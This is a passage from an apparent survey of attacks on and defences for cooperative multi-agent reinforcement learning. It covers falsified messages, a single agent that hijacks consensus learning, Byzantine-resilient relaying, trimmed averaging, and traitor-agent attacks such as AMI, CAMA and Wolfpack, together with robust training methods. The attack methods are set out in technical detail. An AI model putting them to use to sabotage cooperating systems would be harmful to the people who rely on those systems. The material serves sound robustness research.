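In one of Xue and colleagues' StarCraft maps, the team has two ground units, called Roaches, and a flying scout, called an Overseer. Only the scout knows where the enemy is. The filter brought the attacked team's win rate back to about 55%. However, the attacker controlled a randomly chosen agent, which may not have been the scout, and its false messages kept traces of the originals. The result therefore does not show that a filter could recover the enemy's position if the attacker completely replaced the scout's report. Voting could not help here, since each agent in a team of three receives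 only two messages.

A defence for a unique fact has to rely on something other than message content. Encryption can stop an outsider from altering a report in transit, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker may take over the sender and change the message before it is sent. Relaying copies through other agents, as in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), can expose a corrupted link but not a sender who sends every agent the same false message.

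### When most messages are false

Besides citing the risk of exposure, Sun and colleagues justify their assumption that most messages are honest by the resources an attacker needs to corrupt each channel. This is reasonable when the channels are independent. But if all messages pass through one radio relay, or all agents run software with the same flaw, an attacker who can corrupt one message may need few additional resources to corrupt all nine. If five of nine messages are false and support the same harmful action, that action wins the vote even when the agent considers messages one at a time.

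False messages have to agree with one another to defeat Sun and colleagues' method. In an image-recognition task with nine agents, the method still performed well when six of the eight messages that each agent received were random. Random messages rarely point to the same wrong answer, but an attacker can send messages that all do.

The tests by Yu and colleagues could violate this assumption, because they falsified each message with a fixed probability instead of limiting the number of false ones. Each agent in their teams of five receives four messages, and voting can tolerate only one false message. At a probability of 30%, which they used in some tests, two or more messages would be false in about 35% of cases. This may have contributed to the voting method's weaker results.

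Xue and colleagues' filter can work when most of the messages an agent receives are false, if it has trained on the right attack. In each of two StarCraft teams of four, the attacker controlled two agents, so each honest agent received two false messages and one honest one. The filter still restored cooperation, though it needed much more training. It succeeded because its training data labelled the false messages, so it did not have to infer which senders were honest from the messages alone.

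*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that when robots cross-check what they see, hand-designed rules for updating trust can fail if there are many adversaries or if few robots can check one another's observations. It proposes learning how to combine the evidence instead.

### Checking messages against predictions

Newer work also gives the receiver evidence from how its teammates normally behave. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) equips trained agents with a module called Herald, which predicts each teammate's next message. When a message arrives, a verifier measures how far it departs from the prediction and how certain the prediction was. The verifier then adjusts its assessment using the other messages received at the same step, giving more weight to those it rates as more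 reliable. Herald replaces rejected messages with its own predictions.

Herald also fills in messages that never arrive. On a StarCraft map with six agents, the team won 57.9% of battles with perfect communication. When 90% of messages were lost, it won 52.5% with Herald and 13.5% when agents left out the missing messages.

Hu and colleagues then added false messages while keeping the rate of message loss the same. The attacker altered 10 to 30 of a message's 33 fields at random, altered up to that many fields chosen to disrupt the receiver most, or replayed a message from 10 to 30 steps earlier. They report that the verifier restored performance against all three attacks, even when the attacker controlled all six agents and falsified their messages 90% of the time. Herald therefore does not need most messages to be genuine at any one moment. It can draw on the agent's own state, occasional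 genuine messages and the regular behaviour of trained teammates.

An honest report of something unexpected also departs from Herald's prediction, so the verifier may reject it just when the team needs it. Rejecting an altered message can also discard the true information in it. When the attacker altered only 10 fields at random, teams without the verifier sometimes won more often than teams with it, because a mostly true message is better than none when 90% of messages are missing.

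Hu and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each kind of attack and tested it against that kind. Their most sophisticated attacker tried to change the receiver's action but did not try to evade the verifier. Xue and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can learn to get past a fixed filter, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could also learn to get past Herald's verifier.

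Other recent work tries to detect the dishonest agents. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for them among agents that control traffic lights, using their behaviour and how trusted they are in the communication network. With 100 agents, 10% of them under attack, the detector ranked a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 98.2% of the time for two types of attack. With 25 agents, this fell to 84.3% when the attacker inverted observations. Murimi treats detection and mitigation as separate problems, because once a compromised agent is identified, its teammates still need a way to manage without it.

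All these defences also assume that the harm comes through the messages. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that a compromised teammate can do damage directly through its actions, which message filtering cannot undo. For example, a car can announce its route truthfully and still stop in the middle of the junction.

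## Corrupted links and dishonest agents during learning

Some teams exchange messages to learn as well as to act, so a false message can change what the agents learn to pursue.

### Learning by averaging

CTDE gathers all agents' information in one place during training, but some sensor networks and road systems have no central trainer, or could build one only at great cost. Their agents can instead use consensus-based learning, in which each agent learns from its own reward and repeatedly averages its estimates with its neighbours'. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, developed a version that later attacks and defences build on. Unlike in a Dec-POMDP, every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, and each has its own private reward. The goal is to maximise the average of these rewards over time.

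Each agent estimates the team's average reward and the team's value function. In the simplest case, linear approximation, an estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the situation, so an agent can share it by sending the weights. If agent $i$ has weights $\lambda^i$ for the reward estimate and the current features are $f$, its update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde\lambda^i &= \lambda^i + \alpha\,(r^i - f^\top \lambda^i)\, f && \text{(learn from its own reward)}\\
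\lambda^i &\leftarrow \textstyle\sum_k w_{ik}\,\tilde\lambda^k && \text{(average with its neighbours)}
\end{aligned}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $w_{ik}$ is the share that agent $i$ gives to agent $k$'s estimate. The value estimate follows the same two steps. Each agent then improves its own policy, using the team estimates, not its own reward, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

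Suppose three agents face a single situation, so each agent's estimate is one number. Their rewards are 0, 3 and 9, an average of 4. All three estimates start at 0, with a step size of 0.1, and the agents average their estimates with equal weights after each local step. The first local step gives 0, 0.3 and 0.9, so each agent adopts the average, 0.4. The second gives 0.36, 0.66 and 1.26, which average to 0.76. The gap to 4 shrinks by a tenth each time, so all three agents learn the average reward although none sends its own reward.

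### How one agent takes over

Zhang and colleagues listed robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of their algorithms. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that a single agent can take over the network just by leaving out the averaging step. The agent learns from its own reward and sends its estimates as usual, but ignores those it receives.

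If agent 3 does this in the example, its estimate rises to 9. Agents 1 and 2 keep averaging that estimate into their own, which moves theirs towards 9, while nothing moves agent 3's back. The rewards that agents 1 and 2 receive offset this a little, so their estimates settle at 7.75 with a step size of 0.1 and at 8.85 with 0.01. But the convergence proofs for this kind of learning require the step size to shrink towards zero, and the honest agents' rewards then lose all their influence, so every agent's estimate ends up at 9.

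Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove the general result for linear estimates and one attacker. With probability one, every agent's reward and value estimates converge to values that fit only the attacker's reward, and the policies converge to a local optimum for that reward, apart from approximation errors. The attacker can also falsify the reward it learns from and so choose the goal for the whole network.

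The attack was tested on five agents using neural networks in a 6-by-6 grid. Each agent had to reach its own target cell and was penalized for its distance from that cell and for collisions. All five reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker reached its target when there was one. The attacker's reward depended on its own position and collisions, so the others could help it only by keeping out of its way and had no reason to go to their own targets.

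This attack is both an interaction attack and a form of reward corruption. The attacker disrupts the exchange between agents without changing any honest agent's private reward. It doesn't edit recorded rewards, as someone poisoning a dataset would, and in the simplest version its messages accurately reflect its own reward. But the policies learn from an estimate of the team's average reward, and one agent's reward has replaced that average. The two kinds of attack are easy to distinguish when rewards reach the learner separately from the agents' messages. Here, information about rewards travels only through those messages, so corrupting the interaction also corrupts the reward. Honest agents would find it hard to notice that they are pursuing the wrong objective, because they can't see each other's rewards to check how well the team is doing.

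### Recovering a message from its copies

A more tractable problem arises when all the agents are honest and only the links between them are Byzantine. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, addressed it for small problems in which agents can keep a table of values. They then extended the method to learned policies in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the extended version, an attacker may alter or drop at most $F$ transmissions per learning step, and each step works as follows:

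1. Every agent learns from its own reward and sends its new estimates to its neighbours, labelled with its identity.
2. Every agent forwards the estimates it has received to all its neighbours. An agent can therefore receive a teammate's estimates directly and also through each neighbour that the two share.
3. For each teammate, the agent finds the version that appears most often. It accepts this version if at least $r-F$ copies match, and otherwise leaves that teammate out of the step.
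4. The agent averages the accepted estimates with its own. In a team of $n$, each accepted teammate gets a share of $1/n$, and the agent's own estimate gets the rest.

Two agents need $r$ routes of at most two hops between them to exchange estimates reliably. A direct link counts as one route, and so does each shared neighbour. If $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, the attacker can corrupt one of the three copies, but the other two still match and meet the threshold of two. A false version can appear only once, so no agent accepts it. In general, $r$ must be greater than $2F$ so that the threshold is higher than the number of false copies the attacker can produce.

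The network must also satisfy a redundancy condition, which has two parts:

- Every pair of agents has either at least $r$ routes or at most $r-2F-1$.
- If we draw a line between every pair with at least $r$ routes, the lines connect the whole team.

With $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, every pair must have at least three routes or none. If a pair had one or two, the attacker could make one agent accept the other's estimates but not the reverse. For example, if agents 1 and 3 had two routes, the attacker could drop one copy of agent 3's estimates on its way to agent 1. Agent 1 would then leave out agent 3's estimates, while agent 3 still accepted agent 1's. With a single route, the attacker could forge a second, matching copy in one direction.

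One-sided acceptance is harmful even if every accepted number is true. If agent 1 in the earlier example always leaves out agent 3's estimate and gives that weight to its own, the agents agree on 2.5 instead of 4 as the step size shrinks. This happens because agent 1's reward now counts for a half, agent 2's for a third and agent 3's for only a sixth.

A simple way to meet the condition is to choose $r$ agents as hubs and connect each to everyone. In a team of ten, this takes 24 of the 45 possible links for $F = 1$ and 35 for $F = 2$. Ten agents can tolerate at most $F = 4$, which requires all 45 links. Checking whether a network meets the condition takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of agents. Traffic also increases, because a hub in a team of ten sends nine copies of its own estimates and then forwards up to 81 sets of other agents' estimates.

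### The exact-recovery theorem

Suppose the network meets the redundancy condition at every step. For any fixed policies, the theorem states that every agent's estimates converge with probability one to

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\lambda^i_t = \lambda_\theta, \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} v^i_t = v_\theta,$$

where $v^i$ contains the weights of agent $i$'s value estimate, and $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ are exactly the limits that the agents would reach without an attack. When the policies are learning too, they converge to the same set of stable end points as in unattacked learning. These are local optima of the estimated objective, so the attack costs the team nothing, but the team may still miss the best possible policy.

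The proof relies on two facts: the filter accepts only true copies, and which agents accept one another depends only on the network. Given the same random events, an attacked run is therefore identical at every step to an unattacked run of the same method, so the limits follow from known results for ordinary consensus-based learning.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- All agents are honest, both in what they send and in what they forward.
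- The reward and value estimates are linear, with bounded features that do not duplicate one another.
- The attacker corrupts at most $F$ transmissions per step, counting both original and forwarded messages. The agents also need to know $F$ to set their threshold.
- Rewards are bounded, and policies change smoothly and give every action some probability.
- Step sizes shrink at suitable rates, with policies changing more slowly than estimates.

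The last two assumptions are standard in this kind of proof. The assumption that agents are honest is much stronger, and it also allows other defences. If agents signed their messages digitally, for example, a receiver could recognise an altered message and would need only one intact copy, so $F+1$ routes would be enough. Relaying without signatures needs more routes, but it doesn't require agents to hold secret keys.

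### Tests with corrupted links

Lee and Panagou tested the extended method on ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark. Each agent earned a higher reward the closer it was to its assigned place. The attacker picked $F$ of agent 1's links at random and added an offset to every number in the messages they carried. The network changed every 20 episodes but always met the redundancy condition. With both $F = 1$ and $F = 2$, the relaying method reached the same reward that ordinary consensus-based learning reached without an attack. Rewards ended lower for undefended learning and for two methods based on trimmed averaging, in which agents discard the most extreme values before averaging.

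The agents used neural networks, to which the convergence theorem does not apply. But the filter's guarantee does not depend on linearity, so the attack could not affect what the agents learned, and a cleverer attacker with the same budget would have done no better. The comparison is weaker evidence about the trimmed methods, because the experiment did not test them without an attack. Some of their lost reward may have come from discarding honest estimates.

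The earlier test on value tables supports this explanation. Ten robots had to learn which pair of them should carry out each of six tasks. The attacker corrupted one link per communication round and inserted the value 10,000, far above the robots' initial estimates of between 0 and 50. Lee and Panagou found that the robots learned the best pair for all six tasks with relaying, but the wrong pair for four tasks with trimmed averaging. Trimming removes values as extreme as 10,000, so the errors probably came from discarding honest values along with it.

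That earlier method required at least $6F+1$ routes between connected pairs, compared with $2F+1$ in the extended version. However, the earlier attacker could corrupt $F$ links in both directions in each of two rounds, affecting up to four times as many transmissions as the attacker in the extended version. The lower requirement therefore does not mean that the newer filter is three times as efficient.

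### A false report with no second copy

Relaying does not protect against the agent that ignores its neighbours. If that agent altered a teammate's estimates when forwarding them, it would corrupt only one copy, and the copies from other routes could outvote it. But it is the only source of its own estimates, and it sends the same ones to everyone, so all the copies match and everyone accepts them.

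The other agents can sometimes work out what reward a message implies. In the three-agent example, agent 1 holds 0.4 after the first step and then receives 1.26 from agent 3. Agent 1 can calculate that this value implies a reward of 0.4 + 0.86/0.1 = 9, but it cannot tell from this whether agent 3 actually received that reward.

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always find the exact average of the honest agents' rewards when some agents may be dishonest. Suppose four agents receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The honest average is 3 if agent 1 is dishonest and 2 if agent 4 is. If the dishonest agent follows the protocol in both cases, agents 2 and 3 receive the same messages and must reach the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. The argument holds even if every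 agent can communicate directly with every other.

In their earlier paper, Lee and Panagou accurately describe Hairi and colleagues' result as showing that it is generally impossible to evaluate the honest agents' average reward exactly. In their later paper, they cite it for the broader claim that it is generally impossible to learn optimal policies. Hairi and colleagues prove only that agents cannot evaluate a given policy exactly, and a team can sometimes find the best policy without knowing its exact value.

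A small change to the example shows that the broader claim is still correct. Suppose the team chooses between action B, which pays everyone 0, and action A, which appears to pay the four agents −1, 0, 0 and 2. If agent 1 is dishonest, A is better for the honest agents, with an average of 2/3. If agent 4 is dishonest, B is better, because A gives the honest agents an average of −1/3. Agents 2 and 3 again cannot distinguish the two cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

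Counting everyone's true reward, including the dishonest agent's, would not solve the problem. Agent 4 might lose 2 from action A but send the messages it would have sent if it had gained 2. The team's total reward from action A would then be -3 instead of 1, and no other agent would have any evidence of this.

Hairi and colleagues also show a limit on a weaker goal, in which the agents aim only for some weighted average of the honest rewards. With $h$ honest agents and up to $f$ dishonest ones, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $h - f$ of the honest agents' rewards receive any weight. With three honest agents and one dishonest one, the guarantee covers at most two honest agents. An honest agent with an unusual reward can look the same as a dishonest one, so a cautious team may ignore it.

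### What trimmed averaging achieves

Trimmed averaging incurs this loss but limits the damage. In a simple version, each agent discards the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest of the values it has and averages the rest. If at most $H$ agents are dishonest, the result stays within the range of the honest values.

Suppose a liar joins the three agents with rewards of 0, 3 and 9, and every agent discards the highest and lowest values. If the liar claims 1,000, the remaining values are 3 and 9, which average to 6. If it claims −1,000, the remaining values are 0 and 3, which average to 1.5. The liar can therefore move the estimate anywhere between 1.5 and 6, but no further. This is much better than the takeover, in which one agent sets the result, but the estimate can still differ from the true average of 4.

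The limit is weaker when an estimate consists of several numbers and agents trim each one separately, because numbers that each look plausible can together describe a reward that no honest agent has. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in one state and 4 points lower in another. Each agent describes the average reward with two numbers, one for the first state and one for the difference between the states. A dishonest agent that always sends 5 and −10 pushes the estimate for the first state above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives.

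Their alternative first calculates how large an error each neighbour's message implies in the current situation, which reduces the message to one number per estimate. Agents then trim these errors instead of the separate weights, which prevents the overestimate in the example. If at most $H$ agents are dishonest and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, the honest agents' linear estimates are guaranteed to agree with one another and converge to a bounded region around the correct values. A network is $(2H+1)$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least $2H+1$ neighbours outside that group.

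The region grows as the honest agents' rewards differ more, and shrinks to a point if their rewards are always the same. In that case, every honest agent has its own copy of the information that a dishonest agent might falsify, so false messages do no lasting harm.

Figura, Lin and colleagues tested a neural-network version on five agents in a grid, one of them dishonest. The dishonest agent either ignored its neighbours and pursued its own reward, sent constant values, or promoted the reverse of the honest agents' rewards. Without trimming, the honest agents did poorly in all three cases, and the reversed reward made them minimise their own returns. When they discarded the highest and lowest values, they learned near-optimal policies against all three attackers, and trimming barely reduced their performance when there was no attack. Trimming can therefore stop the takeover in practice, even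 though it cannot guarantee the exact average.

The guarantee does not cover what a dishonest agent does in the environment. Honest agents learn policies that are nearly the best available locally given the dishonest agent's behaviour, and only if that behaviour eventually settles.

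## Attacks that exploit how teammates respond

Trained agents react to each other's observed actions as well as to messages, so an agent can mislead its teammates without sending anything false. The attacks described here exploit reactions that the team learned because they usually help, and can work even when every message and link is sound.

### Steering a team from inside

Guo and colleagues trained a StarCraft traitor that learned by trial and error how to make its side lose, and it left two teams without a single win. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives such an agent a second incentive, to change what its teammates do next. The attack, AMI, is black-box. The attacker does not know the victims' networks, cannot alter their observations and cannot choose which agent it controls. Training it requires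 a realistic simulator and copies of the victims, whose policies stay fixed. The attacker sees the full state during training, but afterwards it acts on its own history, like any other agent.

AMI's measure of influence starts from the mutual information between the attacker's action and a victim's next action:

$$I(a^{\text{adv}}_t;\, a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^V_t) = H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^V_t) - H(a^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^{\text{adv}}_t, \mathbf{a}^V_t),$$

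where $\mathbf{a}^V_t$ contains the victims' current actions. Because the victim acts one step later, it has time to see the attacker's move, so this quantity can be above zero even when agents choose independently at each step.

Li and colleagues interpret the last term as the victims' influence on the attacker. An attacker can shrink this term by choosing moves after which the victims are easy to predict, which raises the mutual information without disrupting the victims' behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore drop the term and keep only the victim's uncertainty when the attacker's action is unknown. By itself, this uncertainty does not measure influence, because a victim that tossed a coin at every step would score a full bit whatever the attacker did. It makes more sense as a training reward, because the victims' networks are fixed and only the attacker's behaviour can change the score.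 When Li and colleagues rewarded the attacker for the full mutual information instead, it often did less damage than with no influence reward, and giving the reward more weight weakened the attack further.

Uncertainty is highest when a victim acts at random, but random moves are seldom the most harmful. AMI therefore gives each victim $i$ a target action $b^i$ and scores how likely the victim is to take it:

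$$I_i = -\lVert \bar p_i - \mathbf{1}(b^i)\rVert_1 = -2\left(1-\bar p_i(b^i)\right).$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is a network's prediction of the victim's next action, averaged over the actions the attacker might take, and $\mathbf{1}(b^i)$ puts all the probability on the target action. If the victim has a 10% chance of taking the target action, the score is −1.8, and at 40% it is −1.2. At each step, the attacker receives its reward for harming the team plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these scores.

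A second learner, called the targeted adversarial oracle, picks the target actions. It sees the full state, is used only during training and earns the attacker's reward for harming the team. It is meant to find actions that are harmful in combination, such as several units each shooting at a different enemy, even if no action is the worst one for its unit alone.

It is unclear from the published update rule how the oracle could learn this. The rule sets a target's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Neither depends on the target, because targets have no direct effect on the game, so for any fixed attacker all targets end up with the same value. Li and colleagues reason that targets matter indirectly, by changing the attacker's policy, but the rule does not include that effect. Still, removing the targets weakened the attack on one StarCraft map and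 one simulated robot, so the oracle seems to help.

### Stragglers, joints and a lured robot

Li and colleagues compared AMI with four earlier attacks on teams trained with MAPPO. AMI earned the highest attacker reward in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 tasks were StarCraft battles, in which the attacker earned more when its own side lost units and the enemy did not. The other six were Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, in which the agents each control some joints of the same simulated robot and the attacker tries to slow it down. Attacker reward does not show how many more battles the teams lost.

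In one example, a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the attacker drew some Marines off their route, so the squad reached the enemy in two groups. The first group faced the full enemy force and died. The survivors spread their shots over many enemies instead of concentrating on one, and the attacker then walked forward to be killed. The oracle's targets matched this pattern. Early on, it favoured sending two Marines north while others went directly east, and later it favoured having different Marines attack different enemies.

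The physical test used ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The attacker controlled one robot, and its reward was the distance between the robots. Each attack ran ten times. AMI beat the best earlier attack by 5.43 points on average, a statistically significant difference. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine followed the hostile robot and gathered with it.

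*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the victims in results like these may fail because they have lost an ally, not because the attacker influenced them. In its experiments, making one agent act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. The earlier test with a disabled unit in MMM also showed that losing one unit can badly hurt a team's performance. The problem is worse in MuJoCo, where a joint the attacker controls can physically slow the robot even if no other joint reacts to it.

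The objection applies more to the total damage than to AMI's lead over other attacks, since those attacks also take one agent away from the team. But the lead could still come partly from better use of the hostile agent's own body. A comparison with an absent or idle agent would help separate these effects. The lured robot is the clearest evidence of influence, because it left a group it would otherwise have joined, but that influence was limited, since the other eight victims still gathered.

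### Several hostile agents

If an attacker controls several agents, those agents can share what they see. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends AMI's approach to groups of two to four hostile agents within a team. A network combines their observations into a shared summary, and each hostile agent acts on both this summary and its own view. Two variants attack more selectively to be less conspicuous, but they do less damage.

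Niu and colleagues prove that sharing observations cannot reduce the damage done by the best possible attackers, because attackers can always ignore what they receive. Trained attackers may fall short of the best possible, so the size of the benefit has to be measured by experiment. On four StarCraft maps, with two, three or four hostile agents, the attackers that shared observations earned the highest reward in all 12 cases. Their lead over the best attack without sharing was only 0.07% to 2.94% on 8m and MMM, and 1.48% to 6.47% on the other two maps.

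They attribute the larger gains to maps with mixed unit types and more complex formations. Unit types alone cannot explain the difference, because MMM also has three types of unit. The number of hostile agents mattered much more than sharing. On 8m, adding a third hostile agent raised the sharing attackers' reward by 14%, while sharing beat the best alternative by less than 1% with three hostile agents. As in AMI's experiments, the measure is attacker reward, and the comparison does not separate the attackers' influence on teammates from the loss of allies, which is large when four hostile Marines on 8m leave the team with only half its fighters.

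Niu and colleagues describe their collusive attacks as the first of their kind, but Chen, Liao and Zhao (2024), in *Cuda2*, had already studied injecting traitor agents into a cooperative team. The new element is better described as having the traitors pool observations and divide roles than as using several of them.

### Attacking the helpers

The Wolfpack attack works differently. Its attacker controls no agent permanently but can override any of them, and it knows the full state and the team's value networks. Lee and colleagues designed it in response to a weakness of attacks that hit one agent at a time, which is that teammates can learn to help the victim. Wolfpack also attacks the helpers, in these steps:

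1. It picks one agent at random and replaces its action.
2. It estimates which teammates' values would shift most in response, and selects the top $m$.
3. It replaces those teammates' actions for the next few steps, usually three.

Wolfpack replaces each attacked agent's action with the one that minimizes the estimated team value, given the other agents' actions. In a QMIX team, this is also the agent's own lowest-scoring action, so Wolfpack forces the same action that EGA would force on that agent. The two attacks differ only in which agents they target, when, and how many at once.

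To select the helpers, Lee and colleagues first calculate how much the initial attack lowers the team value:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}),$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action with the first victim's move replaced. They then imitate one step of training that would make up for the loss, and measure how much each teammate's choices would change:

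$$\tilde Q_j = Q_j - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_j}, \qquad D_j = D_{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(Q_j)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\tilde Q_j)\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and softmax turns an agent's scores into probabilities. The $m$ teammates with the largest $D_j$ become the next victims.

This rule does not observe anyone responding. It uses the teammates' histories at the moment of the first hit, before they could have seen its effects, and the update is hypothetical. What the rule measures also depends on a detail that the formula leaves unclear. A teammate's action is the same in both team values, so in VDN, which adds the scores, it cancels out of the difference and no teammate's values shift. If the derivative instead applies only to the team value under attack, the score of the teammate's current action rises by some amount $\delta$, which is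 larger when that score has more weight in the team value. For a small $\delta$,

$$D_j \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the softmax probability of the current action. The rule would then favour teammates whose scores matter most to the team and whose current action has a probability near 50%. These may often be helpers, because healing or guarding matters most when an ally is in danger, but nothing in the calculation guarantees it.

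### Choosing the moment

Wolfpack also has to decide when to start. It estimates the total loss of team value that an attack starting at time $t$ would cause, including the follow-up steps:

$$\Delta Q_t^{\text{WP}} = \sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{\text{WP}}} \Delta Q_{tot,\,l},$$

where $t_{\text{WP}}$ is the number of follow-up steps. Calculating this exactly would mean playing out every possible attack, so a network predicts the coming states and observations. A second network learns to predict the loss directly, which saves computation after training.

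At each step, the attacker predicts the loss from attacking now and from attacking at each of the next 19 steps. It divides all 20 predictions by a temperature $T$, applies softmax, and attacks now with the probability assigned to the current step. Suppose an attack now would reduce the team's value by 2 and an attack at any later step would reduce it by 1. With $T = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the probability of attacking now is 28%. With $T = 0.1$ an immediate attack is almost certain, and with $T = 10$ its probability is under 6%, close to the 5% of a uniformly random choice. Lee and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures were best for training robust teams, because very low ones concentrated the attacks on a few moments and very high ones missed the critical moments.

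In one MMM battle, Wolfpack first strikes at step 6. Over the next three steps, it overrides four teammates: the Medivac trying to heal the victim, a unit positioned to guard it, and two units firing at the enemies that threaten it. Without healing or protection, the victim dies, and the squad loses. In another example from the same map, a simpler rule instead picks the four teammates with the most similar observations. It misses the Medivac and the guard, and they save the victim.

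### How much more damage Wolfpack does

Lee and colleagues tested Wolfpack on six StarCraft maps, against ordinary QMIX squads and squads made more robust by several earlier methods. Besides ROMANCE, these methods include RAP, which trains a team against attackers drawn at random from a group, and ERNIE, which discourages large changes in behaviour when observations or actions change slightly. The table shows average win rates.

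| Training | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE was the best of the earlier methods against EGA, but against Wolfpack it did slightly worse than training on random attacks. Its results ranged from 28.6% on the 8m map to 98.6% on 3s_vs_3z. So training against one value-minimising attack may give little protection against another that forces the same kind of action on different agents.

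Lee and colleagues gave Wolfpack and EGA the same number of attacked steps, but the comparison is uneven because Wolfpack can override several agents in a step and EGA only one. In MMM, Wolfpack can replace up to 26 actions over eight attacked steps, while EGA can replace at most eight. In 8m, the limits are ten for Wolfpack and four for EGA.

Wolfpack attacks only one helper on two of the maps, 3m and 3s_vs_3z, so the budgets there are equal. On 3m, it cut the win rate of ordinary QMIX squads to 31.0%, compared with 66.5% under EGA. On 3s_vs_3z, it was less effective than EGA, with squads winning 84.4% of games under Wolfpack and 72.4% under EGA. Wolfpack's large average advantage therefore probably reflects both better targeting and more replaced actions.

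EGA also did less damage here than in its original tests. On 2s3z, with eight attacked steps, ordinary QMIX squads won 54.0% of battles against EGA and 39.8% against Wolfpack. Yuan and colleagues had reported a 26.7% win rate against EGA on the same map with the same number of attacks. This makes the ranking on that map less certain, but it does not show that EGA is stronger, because the squads and attackers came from separate training runs.

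Better evidence for Wolfpack's targeting comes from tests on 8m and MMM that changed one part of the attack at a time. Wolfpack did more damage than versions that chose the teammates with the most similar observations, struck at random moments, or chose both teammates and moments at random. The choice of initial victim mattered less. On MMM, the attack was only slightly stronger when it chose the agent whose replacement would lower the team value most than when it chose an agent at random.

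### WALL

WALL, short for Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL, trains a team under Wolfpack attacks. In the main experiments, QMIX teams trained normally for one million steps, then under attack for three million more. As with ROMANCE, the attacks did not change the learning algorithm or the rewards.

Lee and colleagues describe the result as teamwork that does not depend on particular helpers. In the MMM example, Wolfpack overrides the same four teammates in a WALL squad, but other units move in front of the victim and focus their fire on the enemies attacking it. The squad wins with more survivors than an ordinary squad had without any attack. On 8m, healthy Marines that are not under attack spread out to divide the enemy's fire and move forward to shield the victim.

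WALL squads won 93.4% of battles against new Wolfpack attackers. They won 93.6% against EGA, more than ROMANCE squads, which had trained against EGA. WALL squads also won more than 90% against Wolfpack when they used VDN or QPLEX, a related method that combines agents' values more flexibly. No other training method averaged more than about 65% in those tests.

Some of this advantage may come from practising against heavier attacks. On MMM, WALL's training allowed up to 52 replaced actions per battle. Training with only one helper under attack produced less robust squads, but those squads also faced fewer replaced actions. The choice of helpers and moments also mattered. Squads trained with Wolfpack's choices did better under Wolfpack than squads trained with random choices and the same number of attacks. Attacks that were too severe hurt training. On 8m, squads learned less when Wolfpack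 attacked four helpers instead of three.

WALL prepares a team for an attacker that wants it to lose, but other attackers may have different aims. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, model a team that does not know its adversary's objective and must plan for a continuous range of possibilities. They make the problem manageable by grouping hostile policies by how they perform against a reference team.

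### Which kind of attack Wolfpack is

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups AMI and Wolfpack because both exploit how honest agents respond, but notes that they need different access. Both aim to make the team do badly. AMI does this by increasing its influence on other agents, which is the opposite of breaking dependence, while Wolfpack is harder to classify.

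Wolfpack is arguably an interaction attack because it selects agents for their relation to the first victim and aims to stop them from helping. While Wolfpack overrides a Medivac, the Medivac's behaviour no longer depends on which ally is hurt, so the squad loses one of its most important dependencies. A definition based on an attack's effect would group Wolfpack with attacks that hide teammates or block messages.

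Wolfpack is arguably a value-minimising attack because it chooses both its replacement actions and when to attack so as to lower the team's estimated value. It also uses that value to select helpers, through the derivative of $\Delta Q_{tot}$ rather than any measured response. It does not need to falsify any message, link or observation.

If Wolfpack overrode agent 2 in the two-door game, it would make the agent open the door that the message does not name. As with inverting the message, the team would lose, but the agents' choices would still be perfectly related.

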